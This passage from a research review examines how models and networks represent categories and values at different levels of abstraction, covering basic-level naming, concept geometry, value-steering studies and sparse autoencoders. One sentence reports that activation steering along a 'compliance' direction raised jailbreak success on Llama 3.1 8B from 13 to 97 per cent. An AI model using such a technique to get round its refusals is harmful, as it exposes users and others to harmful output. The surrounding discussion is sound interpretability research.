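Jacobs and Burkholz argue in *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) that this picture of Muon is incomplete, because developers estimate errors from small random batches of data. The resulting noise partly restores the proportion that Muon removes. When a mode's signal is weak compared with the noise, a single update may push the mode either way, but the average push over many updates is roughly proportional to the signal. Stronger modes then grow faster again, and more layers increase the separation between modes.

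Their evidence from language models is thin. In a model with 162 million parameters, quadrupling the batch size raised a measure of the weights' complexity by about 0.6 per cent, or 0.3 per cent when they scaled the learning rate to match. The increase fits the theory, but a measurement at the end of training cannot show which distinctions the model learned first. Dragutinović and colleagues' network failed to generalise even though they also trained it in batches, so batch noise does not always restore the benefit. How strongly a large model trained with Muon favours broad distinctions probably depends on its batch size, and the linear theory alone cannot predict it.

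### Starting from a trained model

The original theory gives the least guidance about fine-tuning. Saxe and colleagues state in their supplement that their solutions do not describe learning in a network that already has substantial knowledge. In such a network, the modes may interact and the layers may start with unequal strengths, so the formula for learning times is of little use for predicting the order in which fine-tuning changes a language model.

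In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) analysed this situation in an even simpler network, in which each input feature has its own separate path to the output. After pretraining, they replaced the output weights with new ones, much as developers do when they turn a language model into a preference model. Many combinations of features can fit a small amount of new data, and fine-tuning settles on the one with the lowest total penalty. A feature that pretraining used strongly can carry a smaller penalty when it is used again.

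The size of this reduction depends on the weights before pretraining. In some networks, the features learned in pretraining have no effect on fine-tuning, while in others they are reused but hardly change. When the weights in the earlier layers start smaller than those in the later ones, the network can both reuse and refine its features. Anguita and colleagues found matching effects in image classifiers and in transformers that did modular arithmetic, but did not test language models on text.

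If this carries over, feedback on the gearbox case will act mainly through whichever features consistent with it are strongest after pretraining, whether these represent good conduct, honesty or talk about cars. The theory does not predict which these will be, because its features have no hierarchy, so finding out requires measuring what pretrained models contain.

The rule for extending a new property fits preference models somewhat better, since it already assumes a network with existing knowledge. It would apply almost exactly if developers trained only the new output layer. They usually train the whole network, which changes the hidden representations while the feedback is spreading through them. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) observed a related effect: when they edited what a language model represented about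 a concept's direct parent, the model's predictions about higher ancestors sometimes changed to match. For example, a model edited to treat something as a bird might also treat it as an animal. Success varied between models and subject areas.

Applied strictly, the rule implies that a large, thoroughly trained model should apply new feedback only to closely similar cases, because it has already learned to make fine distinctions. Yet fine-tuning on a narrow task has sometimes changed such models' behaviour far beyond that task. Either these models still represent quite different acts similarly, or fine-tuning changes their representations, contrary to the rule's assumption.

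## Whether models favour the basic level for ordinary objects

Psychologists know which level people favour for ordinary objects, so researchers can check whether a model favours the same one. They have no such standard for values. The studies of objects cover language models, image classifiers and vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text.

### Turning the human tests into tests for models

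| Test | In people | In a model |
|---|---|---|
| Default naming | Ask what a picture shows | Ask for a short description, with no hint about level |
| Order of learning | Compare children of different ages | Compare checkpoints saved during training |
| Readout | Compare patterns of brain activity | Fit a probe at each level and compare it with probes for random groups of equal size |
| Intervention | No close equivalent | Add a category's direction to the activations and see which other answers change |
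| Breadth of inference | Teach a new word or fact about one dog and see how far people extend it | Do the same with a few examples |

The readout test includes random groups because categories at different levels differ in size. If dogs make up 1 per cent of the test words and animals 20 per cent, a probe that always outputs "no" is right 99 per cent of the time about dogs and 80 per cent about animals. Random groups of the same sizes would show the same difference, so the researcher can subtract it. The researcher also has to score each probe on words it was not fitted on, because Gemma 2B represents each word with 2,048 numbers, enough for a linear probe to separate almost any two sets of several hundred words perfectly, including random ones.

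Naming measures a model's preference in output, while readout and intervention measure how the model represents things, and the two can differ. A model may write "dog" because people who caption photographs write "dog", even if its activations separate beagles from poodles as cleanly as they separate dogs from cats. In a related finding, *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Change It* (2025) reports that training on pictures made language models better at using their knowledge of categories to answer questions but left the knowledge itself much the same.

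### What models call things

In *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025) tested how two small open models, Llama 3.2 Vision Instruct (11 billion parameters) and Molmo 7B-D, name objects in photographs. They took 50 pictures from each of the 565 categories in Ecoset, a collection of photographs sorted under everyday nouns, and asked for the main subject of each picture "in minimal words". Without the request for brevity, a model might write "passenger plane" once and "plane" several times in the same answer. They counted an answer as basic if it contained the category's name. Llama gave a basic answer for 60 per cent of the 28,250 pictures and Molmo for 52 per cent.

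They take any rate above 50 per cent as a sign of the human preference, because people use basic names most often. But they did not count how many of the other answers were broader, narrower or wrong. A word match can also miss "plane" when the category is "airplane", and it counts "passenger airplane" as basic although the phrase is narrower. The true rates could therefore be higher or lower.

Word frequency is a more serious problem. Ecoset's makers chose its categories partly by how often people use the nouns, so a model that simply used common nouns would score well. Sawyer and colleagues acknowledge that this definition of the basic level may have affected their results. A stricter test would define the basic level by another measure, such as lists of attributes, and include objects whose basic name is rarer than the superordinate one, since people still use the basic name for them.

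Sawyer and colleagues also tested the effect of expertise by telling each model to name the kind of expert who studies the object, say that it was one, and then describe the object. The share of basic answers fell from 60 to 54 per cent in Llama and from 52 to 49 per cent in Molmo. The published test statistics are larger than these counts imply, but with so many pictures the drops are still well beyond chance. It is less clear that they match the shift in human experts, who use more specific names. Answers were limited to 30 tokens, including the opening about expertise, so the model may sometimes have run out before it named the object. In one printed example, a model that had called itself a "Marinier" described "a black anchor with a yellow rope", which still uses a basic name.

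Both models used basic names slightly more often for living things than for other objects (64 per cent compared with 58 per cent in Llama). With the expert prompt, this gap widened to ten points in Llama and nearly disappeared in Molmo.

In *Prompting invokes expert-like downward shifts in multimodal models' conceptual hierarchies* (2024), Leong and Lake had already tried assigning expert roles to two earlier models. GPT-4V, OpenAI's first GPT-4 model to accept images, used more specific names within the assigned expertise, but the open model LLaVA did not. GPT-4V also sometimes became less specific outside that expertise. As a bird expert, for example, it used more basic names for dogs than it did with no assigned role. People who study birds don't lose their knowledge of dog breeds, so Leong and Lake suggest that the model has a middling level of expertise by default, which a prompt can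 raise or lower. The model may also have been imitating how a bird expert writes about dogs. In either case, the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the shift shows that its naming is flexible, not that its stored categories have changed.

Sawyer and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences might strengthen a model's preference for basic-level names, because raters may favour answers at the level they would use themselves. They did not test this, but one could compare a model's answers to the same pictures before and after such training, or have a preference model score "an animal", "a dog" and "a beagle" as answers. Either test would need to control for accuracy, because "a dog" is a safe answer when the breed is uncertain, and raters may be rewarding caution about breeds more than the level itself.

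### Recovering a category from its members

Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025) came closer to comparing two levels on equal terms in *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*. They asked 365 Italian speakers to list kinds of 187 everyday things, such as dogs, firs and drinking glasses, from 12 superordinate categories. They then gave eight models lists of up to ten of the kinds that people named most readily. Each model completed a sentence of the form "these are types of …", and the researchers took the category name that made the whole sentence most probable as the model's answer.

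The models chose the right basic category 84 to 98 per cent of the time and the right superordinate category only 38 to 64 per cent of the time, even though there were 187 basic names to choose from and 12 superordinate ones. Guessing would have been right about 0.5 per cent of the time at the basic level and 8 per cent at the superordinate level.

Part of this advantage comes from subordinate names that contain the basic name. The Italian for "Christmas tree", for example, is *abete di Natale*, literally "Christmas fir", which contains the basic name *abete*. Many other subordinate names follow this pattern. Pedrotti and colleagues also suspect that specific kinds appeared beside their basic names more often than beside their superordinate ones in the models' training data. Accuracy also varied among the superordinate categories. It was nearly perfect for animals and vehicles but poor for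 hobbies, stationery and "furnishing", which was a separate option from "furniture". A fairer test would leave out kinds whose names contain the answer and use superordinate categories that are easy to tell apart.

The models had more trouble when they had to produce kinds themselves. Between 53 and 82 per cent of the kinds each model listed appeared at all in a large collection of Italian web text. Many of the rest copied the form of a real name, such as the "white Scotch fir" that Llama 3.1 70B invented. Even among valid answers, the five that a model produced most readily overlapped by at most 24 per cent with the five that people produced most readily. For dogs, people's top five included the dachshund and the chihuahua, while the model Nemo listed the beagle and the husky.

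Such differences do not show that the models lack subordinate categories. A beagle is as much a kind of dog as a dachshund is, and Llama 3.1 70B listed 26 real kinds of orchid, while people listed only five. The models seem to know many subordinate names but to retrieve them in a different order from people, and sometimes to make names up by rule.

### Broad categories and typical members

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared the internal representations of more than 40 models with ratings that psychologists collected in the 1970s for 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds. An algorithm grouped each model's vectors for the items into clusters, which were scored on how well they matched the human categories, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The average score was about 0.45 for the models' input vectors and 0.55 at each model's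 best layer. BERT-large, an old model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, more than many models a hundred times its size. Word2vec did about as well as recent language models, which suggests that simple statistics of which words occur together are enough to produce much of this structure.

The models did worse at capturing how typical an item is of its category. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so the researchers tested whether more typical items had vectors closer to that of the category's name. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models of the kind used in chatbots. The layers that separated the categories best also matched human typicality judgements less well than the initial vectors did. Shani and colleagues describe this as a loss of fine distinctions, but these are distinctions between members of one category. Most of their categories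 were superordinate, and they did not test whether the models separate beagles from poodles.

They also compared groupings with a formula that could in principle identify a preferred level:

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta D.$$

$I(X;C)$ is the number of bits of information that an item's category gives about which item it is, $D$ is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its category, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two. Lower scores are better. Finer categories raise $I(X;C)$ and lower $D$. The scores below are for the earlier example of eight objects with 21 features, in two groups of two pairs.

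| Grouping | Bits | Spread $D$ | Score with $\beta=1$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One collection | 0 | 3.38 | 3.38 |
| Two groups | 1 | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| Four pairs | 2 | 0.50 | **2.50** |
| Eight single objects | 3 | 0 | 3.00 |

The pairs rank first when $\beta$ is between about 0.7 and 2. Below that range the undivided collection ranks first, and above it the single objects do. Doubling the length of every vector has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by four, which here would move the best level from pairs to single objects. The formula therefore can't identify a model's basic level unless there is an independent reason for the choice of $\beta$ and scale.

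Shani and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1 and found that the models' clusters scored better than human categories. They conclude that models compress information more aggressively than people do. But their clustering method minimises spread, one of the two terms in the formula, so its clusters had an advantage over categories that people formed for other reasons.

To study the order in which categories form, they followed the language model OLMo-7B through 57 checkpoints. Its match with human categories rose from almost nothing to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps, then improved slowly. So broad categories form early, as the linear theory of learning would predict, but finding out which level forms first would require also testing narrower categories from the same hierarchies.

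### The geometry of hierarchical concepts

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) asked in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* how a model's vectors for "animal", "bird" and "mammal" should be related. They worked with the last step of a language model, which scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the final activation and that token's output vector. By their definition, a direction represents "animal" if adding it to the final activation makes animal words more probable without changing the odds between different kinds of animal. A direction that also favoured birds over mammals would mix "animal" with "bird".

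This requires every animal word to have the same dot product with the animal vector $\ell_{\text{animal}}$, so that adding the vector raises the scores of "dog" and "eagle" equally. Park and colleagues proved that a narrower concept is then the broader one plus a refinement at right angles to it:

$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{bird}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0.$$

They tested this on WordNet nouns in Gemma 2B, estimating each concept's vector from 70 per cent of its words. The remaining words' dot products with that vector were also close to the predicted value, while those of random words were near zero. The next table shows how adding a direction for a broad contrast affected the scores.

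| Direction added | Average change for that contrast | Narrower contrast | Average change |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 | Crystal to food | 0.38 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 | Athlete to player | −0.15 |

A change of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal word against a plant word by about 170, while the average odds of a mammal word against a reptile word barely change. Individual word pairs varied more, with a standard deviation of 1.1 to 1.5 for the narrower contrasts. The changes depend only on the output vectors, whatever text the model has read, so they describe the geometry of the last layer rather than what the model would write.

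Right angles are weak evidence by themselves, because random vectors with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a critique of the first version of the paper, ran the same analysis on nonsense categories, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". These categories produced the same pattern as animals, and so did emotions, even joy and sadness, which one might expect to point in opposite directions.

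Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines and explained the ones added in the second version. The right angle disappeared when a random concept replaced the true parent, so high dimensions alone did not explain the result. But the right angle remained when the researchers shuffled the vectors among the words, because the words for "bird" are all among the words for "animal", and this overlap is enough to produce a right angle whatever the words mean. The researchers removed the overlap by estimating each concept from a separate random 70 per cent of its words. The right angle then remained for the real vectors but not for the shuffled ones, which had a cosine of about −0.2.

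This is good evidence that the model's output vectors reflect the hierarchy, but not that they favour any one level. The predicted relation is the same between "animal" and "bird" as between "bird" and any kind of bird. Nava and Wyart also found angles close to 90 degrees in artificial vectors built only from the average tendency of related words to occur together. They conclude that the pattern need not come from a special mechanism for handling hierarchies. Their theory also gives the middle levels no advantage, because it predicts that the broadest distinctions are the strongest.

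Park and colleagues' method also requires each word to be a single token. Sakata and colleagues developed an alternative for longer names, which uses the representation of a child, such as "Babe Ruth", in an earlier layer to predict that of its parent, such as "baseball player", in a later one. They distinguish between testing whether a parent can be recovered or changed in this way and the harder test of whether the change fits the rest of the hierarchy. A comparison of levels would need to apply the harder test at each level.

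### Training with labels at different levels

Image classifiers offer a more direct test of whether it matters how abstract the training labels are, because researchers can choose the labels. In *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels*, Peterson, Soulos and colleagues (2018) took a network trained on 1,000 narrow labels, such as breeds of dog, and trained another of the same design on 308 basic labels for the same pictures. They compared both networks' representations with people's similarity ratings for 120 pictures. The network with narrow labels explained 38 per cent of the variation in the ratings, and the one with basic labels explained 57 per cent. A network trained first on narrow labels, with its last layers then retrained on basic ones, also reached 57 per cent.

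Training on basic labels also produced structure above the basic level. The network's representations divided into natural things, artificial things and dogs, although no label marked the division between natural and artificial. Dogs made up over a tenth of the pictures. Training on narrow labels produced no clear hierarchy. However, Peterson and colleagues note that an earlier network with a different design, trained only on narrow labels, had explained the similarity ratings about as well. The networks trained on basic and narrow labels also differed in how many categories they had to learn. Training on 308 random groups of the narrow categories would have shown whether the benefit came from the basic level or from having fewer labels.

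Peterson and colleagues then tested inference with a task that psychologists had used with children and adults. Participants see one or more Dalmatians labelled "dax" and decide which other things are daxes. People who have seen one Dalmatian often include other dogs, but do so less after seeing three. The researchers made the probability of including a picture proportional to $e^{-nd}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $d$ is the picture's distance from their average. If another Dalmatian is at distance 0.5 and a poodle at distance 1, the poodle is 61 per cent as likely as that Dalmatian to be included after one example, and 22 per cent as likely after three. The formula itself produces this narrowing, so only the initial breadth is evidence about the network. That breadth was much greater in the networks trained with basic labels, because those labels had brought the breeds closer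 together.

More recent networks are weakest at capturing broad relations. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, asked 473 people to pick the odd one out of three pictures. Some sets showed three broadly different things, some showed things from a single category, and others tested whether people noticed a boundary between categories. The table shows how often the models chose the same picture as most people, where chance is 33 per cent.

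| Type of set | Original models | After retraining | Agreement among people |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Broadly different things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Things from one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Boundary between categories | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The models did best on the boundary sets, but so did people, and a set with an obvious outsider is easier at any level. Agreement among people is therefore a more informative benchmark. The best original models matched or exceeded it at category boundaries and came close within categories, while the worst were near chance on broad relations. One network placed lizards near plants and fruit because they had similar colours, textures and backgrounds.

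To improve this, Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a large model to existing human odd-one-out choices. They used it to judge many new sets of three pictures, two from one broad cluster and one from another, then trained other networks to reproduce its judgements. In those networks, pictures from the same basic category moved closer together, those that shared only a superordinate category moved somewhat closer, and those from different superordinate categories moved apart. The networks also became better at learning new categories from a single labelled picture in 32 of 40 comparisons. Feedback that emphasised broad relations therefore helped with narrower ones too, although the judgements also contained information about how similar the two pictures from the same cluster were.

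Two of Google's Gemini models roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better original image networks but did worse than the retrained ones, so adding language had not removed the problem. *The LLM Bottleneck* (2026) attributes open vision-language models' difficulty with hierarchies to the language model itself. Muttenthaler and colleagues similarly expect that language models may neglect broad relations, because predicting the next word mainly requires choosing among close competitors. That expectation is hard to reconcile with the broad distinctions in Gemma's output vectors, unless a model can contain those distinctions and still fail to use them when it compares things.

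### What carries over to values

Models could produce the naming results just by copying human word use. For values, such copying would not predict one preferred level, because people describe a colleague with a specific word like "honest" but a fraud with a general one like "wrong". A model that had learned only these habits would switch levels in the same way, so counts of its value words would depend on which situations the test included.

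Invented categories, like the fictitious tools in the psychological experiments, would show whether models favour the basic level because they copy human usage or because that level has a real advantage. An experimenter could describe a fictional society with its own virtues, name them at three levels, and mention each name equally often. If a model then learned the middle-level names from the fewest examples, their frequency in human text could not be the reason.

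The geometric methods only partly transfer to values. "Honesty" can be treated much like "bird", but "telling a buyer about a known fault" is a phrase, and whether an act fits it depends on the rest of the story. Opposites are also hard to separate. When Park estimated vectors for joy and sadness from the critics' word lists, the vectors had a cosine of 0.22, so they pointed in slightly similar directions. A vector estimated from words for honesty might also contain much of what honesty and dishonesty share, such as talk about telling and hiding things. Researchers would need to contrast honest acts with dishonest ones on the same subject, and to use separate examples for "good" and "honest" so that overlap between the lists does not create a hierarchy.

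The studies of image labels suggest that the level of the labels used in training can change how a network groups things, including at levels the labels don't cover. But a preference model learns from raters' choices between two answers, which come with no category name such as "dog" to show which examples belong together, so it has to learn its own grouping.

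## How language models represent values internally

Researchers who look for values inside a language model usually start from a list made by psychologists. They find a direction in the model's activations for each value on the list, then check whether the directions are arranged in the order the psychologists' theory predicts. This method can reveal structure among the model's value concepts. It is less suited to finding whether the model represents values mainly at one level of abstraction, because the list determines most of the levels researchers examine.

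### Directions for twenty values

*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 values, the 19 in Schwartz's refined theory, which places values on a circle, and objectivity, a later addition. Its dataset has 26,428 items, each with a question, a value, an answer that expresses the value and an answer that is neutral about it. Nearly all the items came from a collection of 9,324 arguments that annotators had labelled with the values behind them. An argument's conclusion became the question, its premise became the value-expressing answer, and a language model wrote the neutral answer. The researchers checked 100 of the generated answers by hand and judged 89 valid.

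To find a direction, the researchers ran 200 items for each value through a model and recorded the activations at the layer where the two kinds of answer were easiest to tell apart. The simplest of their seven methods, contrastive activation addition (CAA), is a common steering method that subtracts the average activation for one kind of answer from the average for the other. Three other methods start from the same contrast. The remaining three start from the model's output and search for a change in the activations that makes the model choose the value-expressing answer. This change need not resemble the model's own representation of the value.

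Abootorabi and colleagues then subtracted the average of all 20 directions from each one and measured the cosine similarity between every pair, which is 1 for matching directions and −1 for opposite ones. Neighbouring values on the circle are 18 degrees apart, so two values $k$ steps apart should have a similarity of $\cos(18^\circ \times k)$. This is 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values a quarter of the circle apart and −1 for opposite values. The circle correlation measures how closely the ranking of the 190 measured similarities matches the predicted ranking.

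Each pair of values has a distance in the hierarchy. Caring and dependability are at distance 1 because both are kinds of benevolence. Caring and tolerance are at distance 2 because they share only the higher-order group of self-transcendence. Values with no clear relation are at distance 5, and values in opposing groups, such as caring and dominance, are at distance 10. The hierarchical correlation measures how closely similarity follows this order.

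The table gives both correlations for Alibaba's open model Qwen3.5-9B before and after instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

| Method | Starts from | Circle: base | Circle: tuned | Hierarchy: base | Hierarchy: tuned |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sparse activation steering | Contrast, in sparse-autoencoder features | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| CAA | Contrast | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
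| SphericalSteer | Contrast | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| ODESteer | Contrast | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| No steering | Average activations for each value | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| BiPO | Output | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| OPT | Output | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| COLD-Steer | Output | 0.03 | −0.06 | 0.00 | −0.03 |

With the best method, the circle accounts for about a quarter of the variation in similarity. Schwartz's circle fits human questionnaires only approximately, so a perfect match would be surprising. The published significance levels, some below one in a trillion, overstate the certainty because the 190 pairs come from only 20 directions and are not independent. But the pattern held when the researchers drew a new set of items and when they had a language model paraphrase every question and answer. Larger models also fit better. With CAA, the circle correlation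 rose from 0.25 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model (0.8 billion parameters) to 0.46 in the 9-billion-parameter one. Comparisons between model families are less reliable because Abootorabi and colleagues report both 0.37 and 0.50 for CAA on Llama 3.1 8B.

Part of the fit may come from the labels. The 9,324 arguments produced more than 25,000 items because annotators often assigned several values to one argument. If they tended to label the same arguments with both caring and concern for equality, the items for those two values would overlap, and so would the directions. When Abootorabi and colleagues used single-value arguments where they could, about half the time, the best method's circle correlation in the base model fell from 0.51 to 0.31. The correlation without steering also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12, so the change in sample probably explains some of the drop.

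Subtracting the average direction was sensible because people wrote most of the value-expressing answers and a language model wrote the neutral ones, so every raw direction contains some of the difference between human and machine prose. But the subtraction also removes anything else that the 20 directions share. They might well share a general direction for good conduct, and the method would then discard this most inclusive level before measuring anything.

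### A circle or a hierarchy

The hierarchical correlation is weaker evidence for levels of abstraction than its name suggests. Each of Schwartz's groups is a section of the circle, so values in the same group are also close together on it. A model that represented a smooth circle with no groups would still score well above zero.

To tell whether a model represents values as a smooth circle or as groups, one would have to compare pairs of values that are equally far apart on the circle. For example, societal security and tradition are neighbours within the conservation group, while objectivity and freedom of thought are neighbours across the border between self-transcendence and openness to change. On a smooth circle, both pairs should be equally similar. If the model has groups, neighbours within a group should on average be more similar than neighbours across a border. The 20 directions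 are enough to make this comparison, and to test whether shifting the borders by one value makes the groups fit less well.

Abootorabi and colleagues repeated their analysis with six moral foundations from a revised version of Moral Foundations Theory. The theory groups these into two families, individualizing (care and equality) and binding (proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity). For three of the contrast methods, the average cosine similarity was about 0.1 higher within families than between them. People did not follow this division when Landy and Bartels asked them to predict an offender's behaviour. The model may therefore differ from people, but the comparison uses only 15 pairs of foundations, and nobody tested the model against the tree that Landy and Bartels derived.

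### Steering one value and measuring the others

If a direction represents a value, and not just a way to pick answers on a multiple-choice test, steering along it should affect related values too. Abootorabi and colleagues steered each model toward one value at a time and measured how often it chose answers that expressed each of the other 19. Some directions have stronger effects overall and some values are easier to promote, so the researchers subtracted the average for the direction and the average for the value from each change, leaving the effect specific to that pair of values. They then averaged this effect at each of the ten possible distances on the circle and calculated how consistently it fell as distance grew, where 1 is a perfectly consistent decline.

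In Qwen3.5-9B, the contrast methods scored between 0.33 and 0.83, and the output-based methods between 0.08 and 0.20. In Llama 3.1 8B, the contrast methods scored between 0.43 and 0.99, but the output-based methods scored below zero, meaning they tended to help opposing values more than neighbouring ones.

In Qwen, the output-based methods were not much worse than the contrast methods at promoting the target value. They raised the choice of value-expressing answers by 5.5 to 9.6 percentage points, compared with 9.4 to 11.7 for the contrast methods. The gap was larger in Llama, where the output-based methods gained only 6 to 7.5 points and three of the contrast methods gained 18 to 20. Weak steering alone may not explain the disorder, however, because ODESteer gained just 6.6 points in Llama and its effects still fell with distance.

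All of this transfer is between values at the same level of abstraction. Caring and tolerance, for example, are at the same level, so steering toward one and measuring the other does not test whether an effect passes between levels. To test that, one could steer toward self-transcendence as a whole and measure caring, or steer toward caring and measure every other part of self-transcendence. The 20-value list has no separate items for the broader groups or for particular acts.

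### Values with and without a prompt

The items in *Steering Geometry* are arguments that people wrote for other purposes. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2026) instead uses the models' own answers to 26,334 questions from real users. Han, Lim and colleagues collected one set of answers with no instruction about values, which they call intrinsic, and another after an instruction such as "You value Stimulation", which they call prompted. They used a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge whether each answer expressed a given value. For each of Schwartz's ten original values, they then subtracted averages as in CAA.

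This gave two directions per value, and Han and colleagues calculated the axis the two have most in common. They then reduced the ten shared axes to their main components. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the first two components explained 72.5 per cent of the variance, compared with about 22 per cent for ten unrelated directions of equal length. The values therefore differ mostly along two broad contrasts. The linear theory of Saxe and colleagues gives reason to expect a similar result, because its strongest modes for a circle are the longest waves, and two of those are enough to draw the circle.

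Han and colleagues measured the match with Schwartz's circle by Procrustes analysis, which rotates, mirrors and resizes one figure to fit another. The fit had an $R^2$ of about 0.6 to 0.7 for the four higher-order groups and was better than chance for the ten single values. A figure with fewer points is easier to fit, so these results don't by themselves show that the model represents the broader level better. Four points scattered at random on a plane average an $R^2$ of 0.5 against the corners of a square, while ten random points average only about 0.17 against ten evenly spaced points on a circle. Comparing the levels would require subtracting from each the fit expected by chance at that level.

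The shared axes seem to encode the meaning of the values. Han and colleagues looked for individual neurons that contribute to these axes and had another model describe what activates each one. Many responded to fairly abstract matters, such as institutional risk for security or collective welfare for universalism. Neurons specific to the prompted directions responded more to single words such as "warning" or "threat", and those specific to the intrinsic directions responded to typical situations, such as personal projects and overcoming setbacks for achievement. So one model can have both broad and narrow neurons for the same value, although automatic descriptions show only roughly how broad each neuron is.

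To isolate what the prompts add, Han and colleagues subtracted the intrinsic direction for each value from the prompted one. The ten differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.48. They interpret the shared component as compliance with instructions. When they steered Llama 3.1 8B along it, the success rate of attempts to obtain harmful answers rose from 13 to 97 per cent on one standard test. A component shared by many value directions therefore need not represent a superordinate value, and any supposed direction for "good" needs to be tested for its effects on the model.

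### Broad groups in value detection

If broad groups are useful to a model, knowing the group should help it identify the specific value. Yeste and Rosso (2026) tested this in *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*, using about 74,000 sentences from news articles and party manifestos that annotators had labelled with the nineteen refined values. Yeste and Rosso derived labels for eight broader categories from these annotations. For example, a sentence counted as "conservation" if it expressed any of the seven values in that group. The main classifier was DeBERTa, a fairly small language model fine-tuned for the task.

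In the hierarchical version, the classifier could output a specific value only if it had first detected the broader category. Yeste and Rosso scored each system with F1, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. The best hierarchical system scored lower than the best direct classifier in seven of the eight categories, though usually by less than 0.02. For the eleven values in the broad category "growth", the hierarchical system scored 0.271 and the direct classifier scored 0.286.

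This result is limited evidence about representations, because a gate of this kind can only remove detections. For example, if the classifier recognises social focus in 70 per cent of the sentences that express caring, the hierarchical version can find caring in at most 70 per cent of them, however well it recognises caring itself. Yeste and Rosso conclude that broad groups are too brittle to use as a hard filter. They suggest using them as a softer hint, but did not test this. The labels are also noisy. In *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026), Yeste and Rosso report that the corpus's annotators agreed only moderately (0.486, where 1 is perfect agreement) before curators reviewed their labels.

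A classifier can score higher on one broad category of values than another because that category is more common. Conservation appears in about 20 per cent of sentences and openness to change in about 8 per cent. The best classifier for this pair scored 0.50 on conservation and 0.34 on openness, but a classifier that answered "yes" to every sentence would score 0.33 on conservation and 0.15 on openness. The improvement over this baseline is similar for both categories, at 0.17 for conservation and 0.19 for openness.

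### A taxonomy from real conversations

All these studies impose a list of values. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) instead derived its list from conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude models, mostly Claude 3.5 Sonnet, during one week of February 2025. Of 700,000 conversations, the study kept the 308,210 that called for subjective judgement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each one and named the values that the assistant's answers expressed. This produced 3,307 distinct values, from "helpfulness", which appeared in 23.4 per cent of the conversations, to rare ones such as "filial piety".

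Huang and colleagues arranged these values in a taxonomy with 266 categories above the single values, 26 above those, and five at the top: practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal. The researchers decided in advance that there would be four levels and five top categories, so the taxonomy should not be read as a map of levels inside Claude. A formula then set a target for each level in between of about 11 per cent as many categories as the level below. To group the values, they turned the labels into vectors with a separate, much smaller model and applied a standard clustering algorithm. A Claude model named and refined the clusters, and people edited the names. The procedure did not use the activations of the model whose values it describes.

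The labels are more interesting than the taxonomy here, because in choosing them Claude was in effect naming values. It tended to write "transparency" or "professionalism" rather than "goodness" or a description of the particular act. It also wrote narrower versions of one value, such as "patient autonomy" and "learner autonomy". However, the instructions called for one to four words, "as accurate and precise as possible", which discourages both very broad names and long descriptions. In a fairer naming test, Claude would be asked what was good or bad about an answer, with no instructions about length or precision.

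### How a sparse autoencoder can hide a level

The strongest objection to using such studies to infer the level of abstraction at which a model represents values is that researchers usually choose the level in advance. Abootorabi and colleagues could find directions for 20 values because they had 20 sets of items, and with ten sets they would have found ten. Sparse autoencoders need no such list, but researchers still choose the number of features, which affects which levels appear.

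In larger autoencoders, a broad feature tends to break up into narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. A small autoencoder might have one feature for honesty, while a larger one might have separate features for disclosing faults, admitting mistakes and crediting sources. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) cites a finding that when researchers doubled the number of features, only a third of the larger autoencoder's features represented new concepts. The others represented much the same concepts as before, more sparsely.

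After a feature for honesty splits, the resulting features are still recognisable as kinds of honesty. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a less visible fault called feature absorption, in which a broad feature fails to activate in certain cases because a narrower feature covers them instead. For example, one autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 2B had a feature that was active on nearly every word beginning with S, but not on "short". A separate feature for "short" was active instead, and it also carried the information about the initial letter. When the researchers removed that information from the "short" feature, the feature no longer affected the model's spelling.

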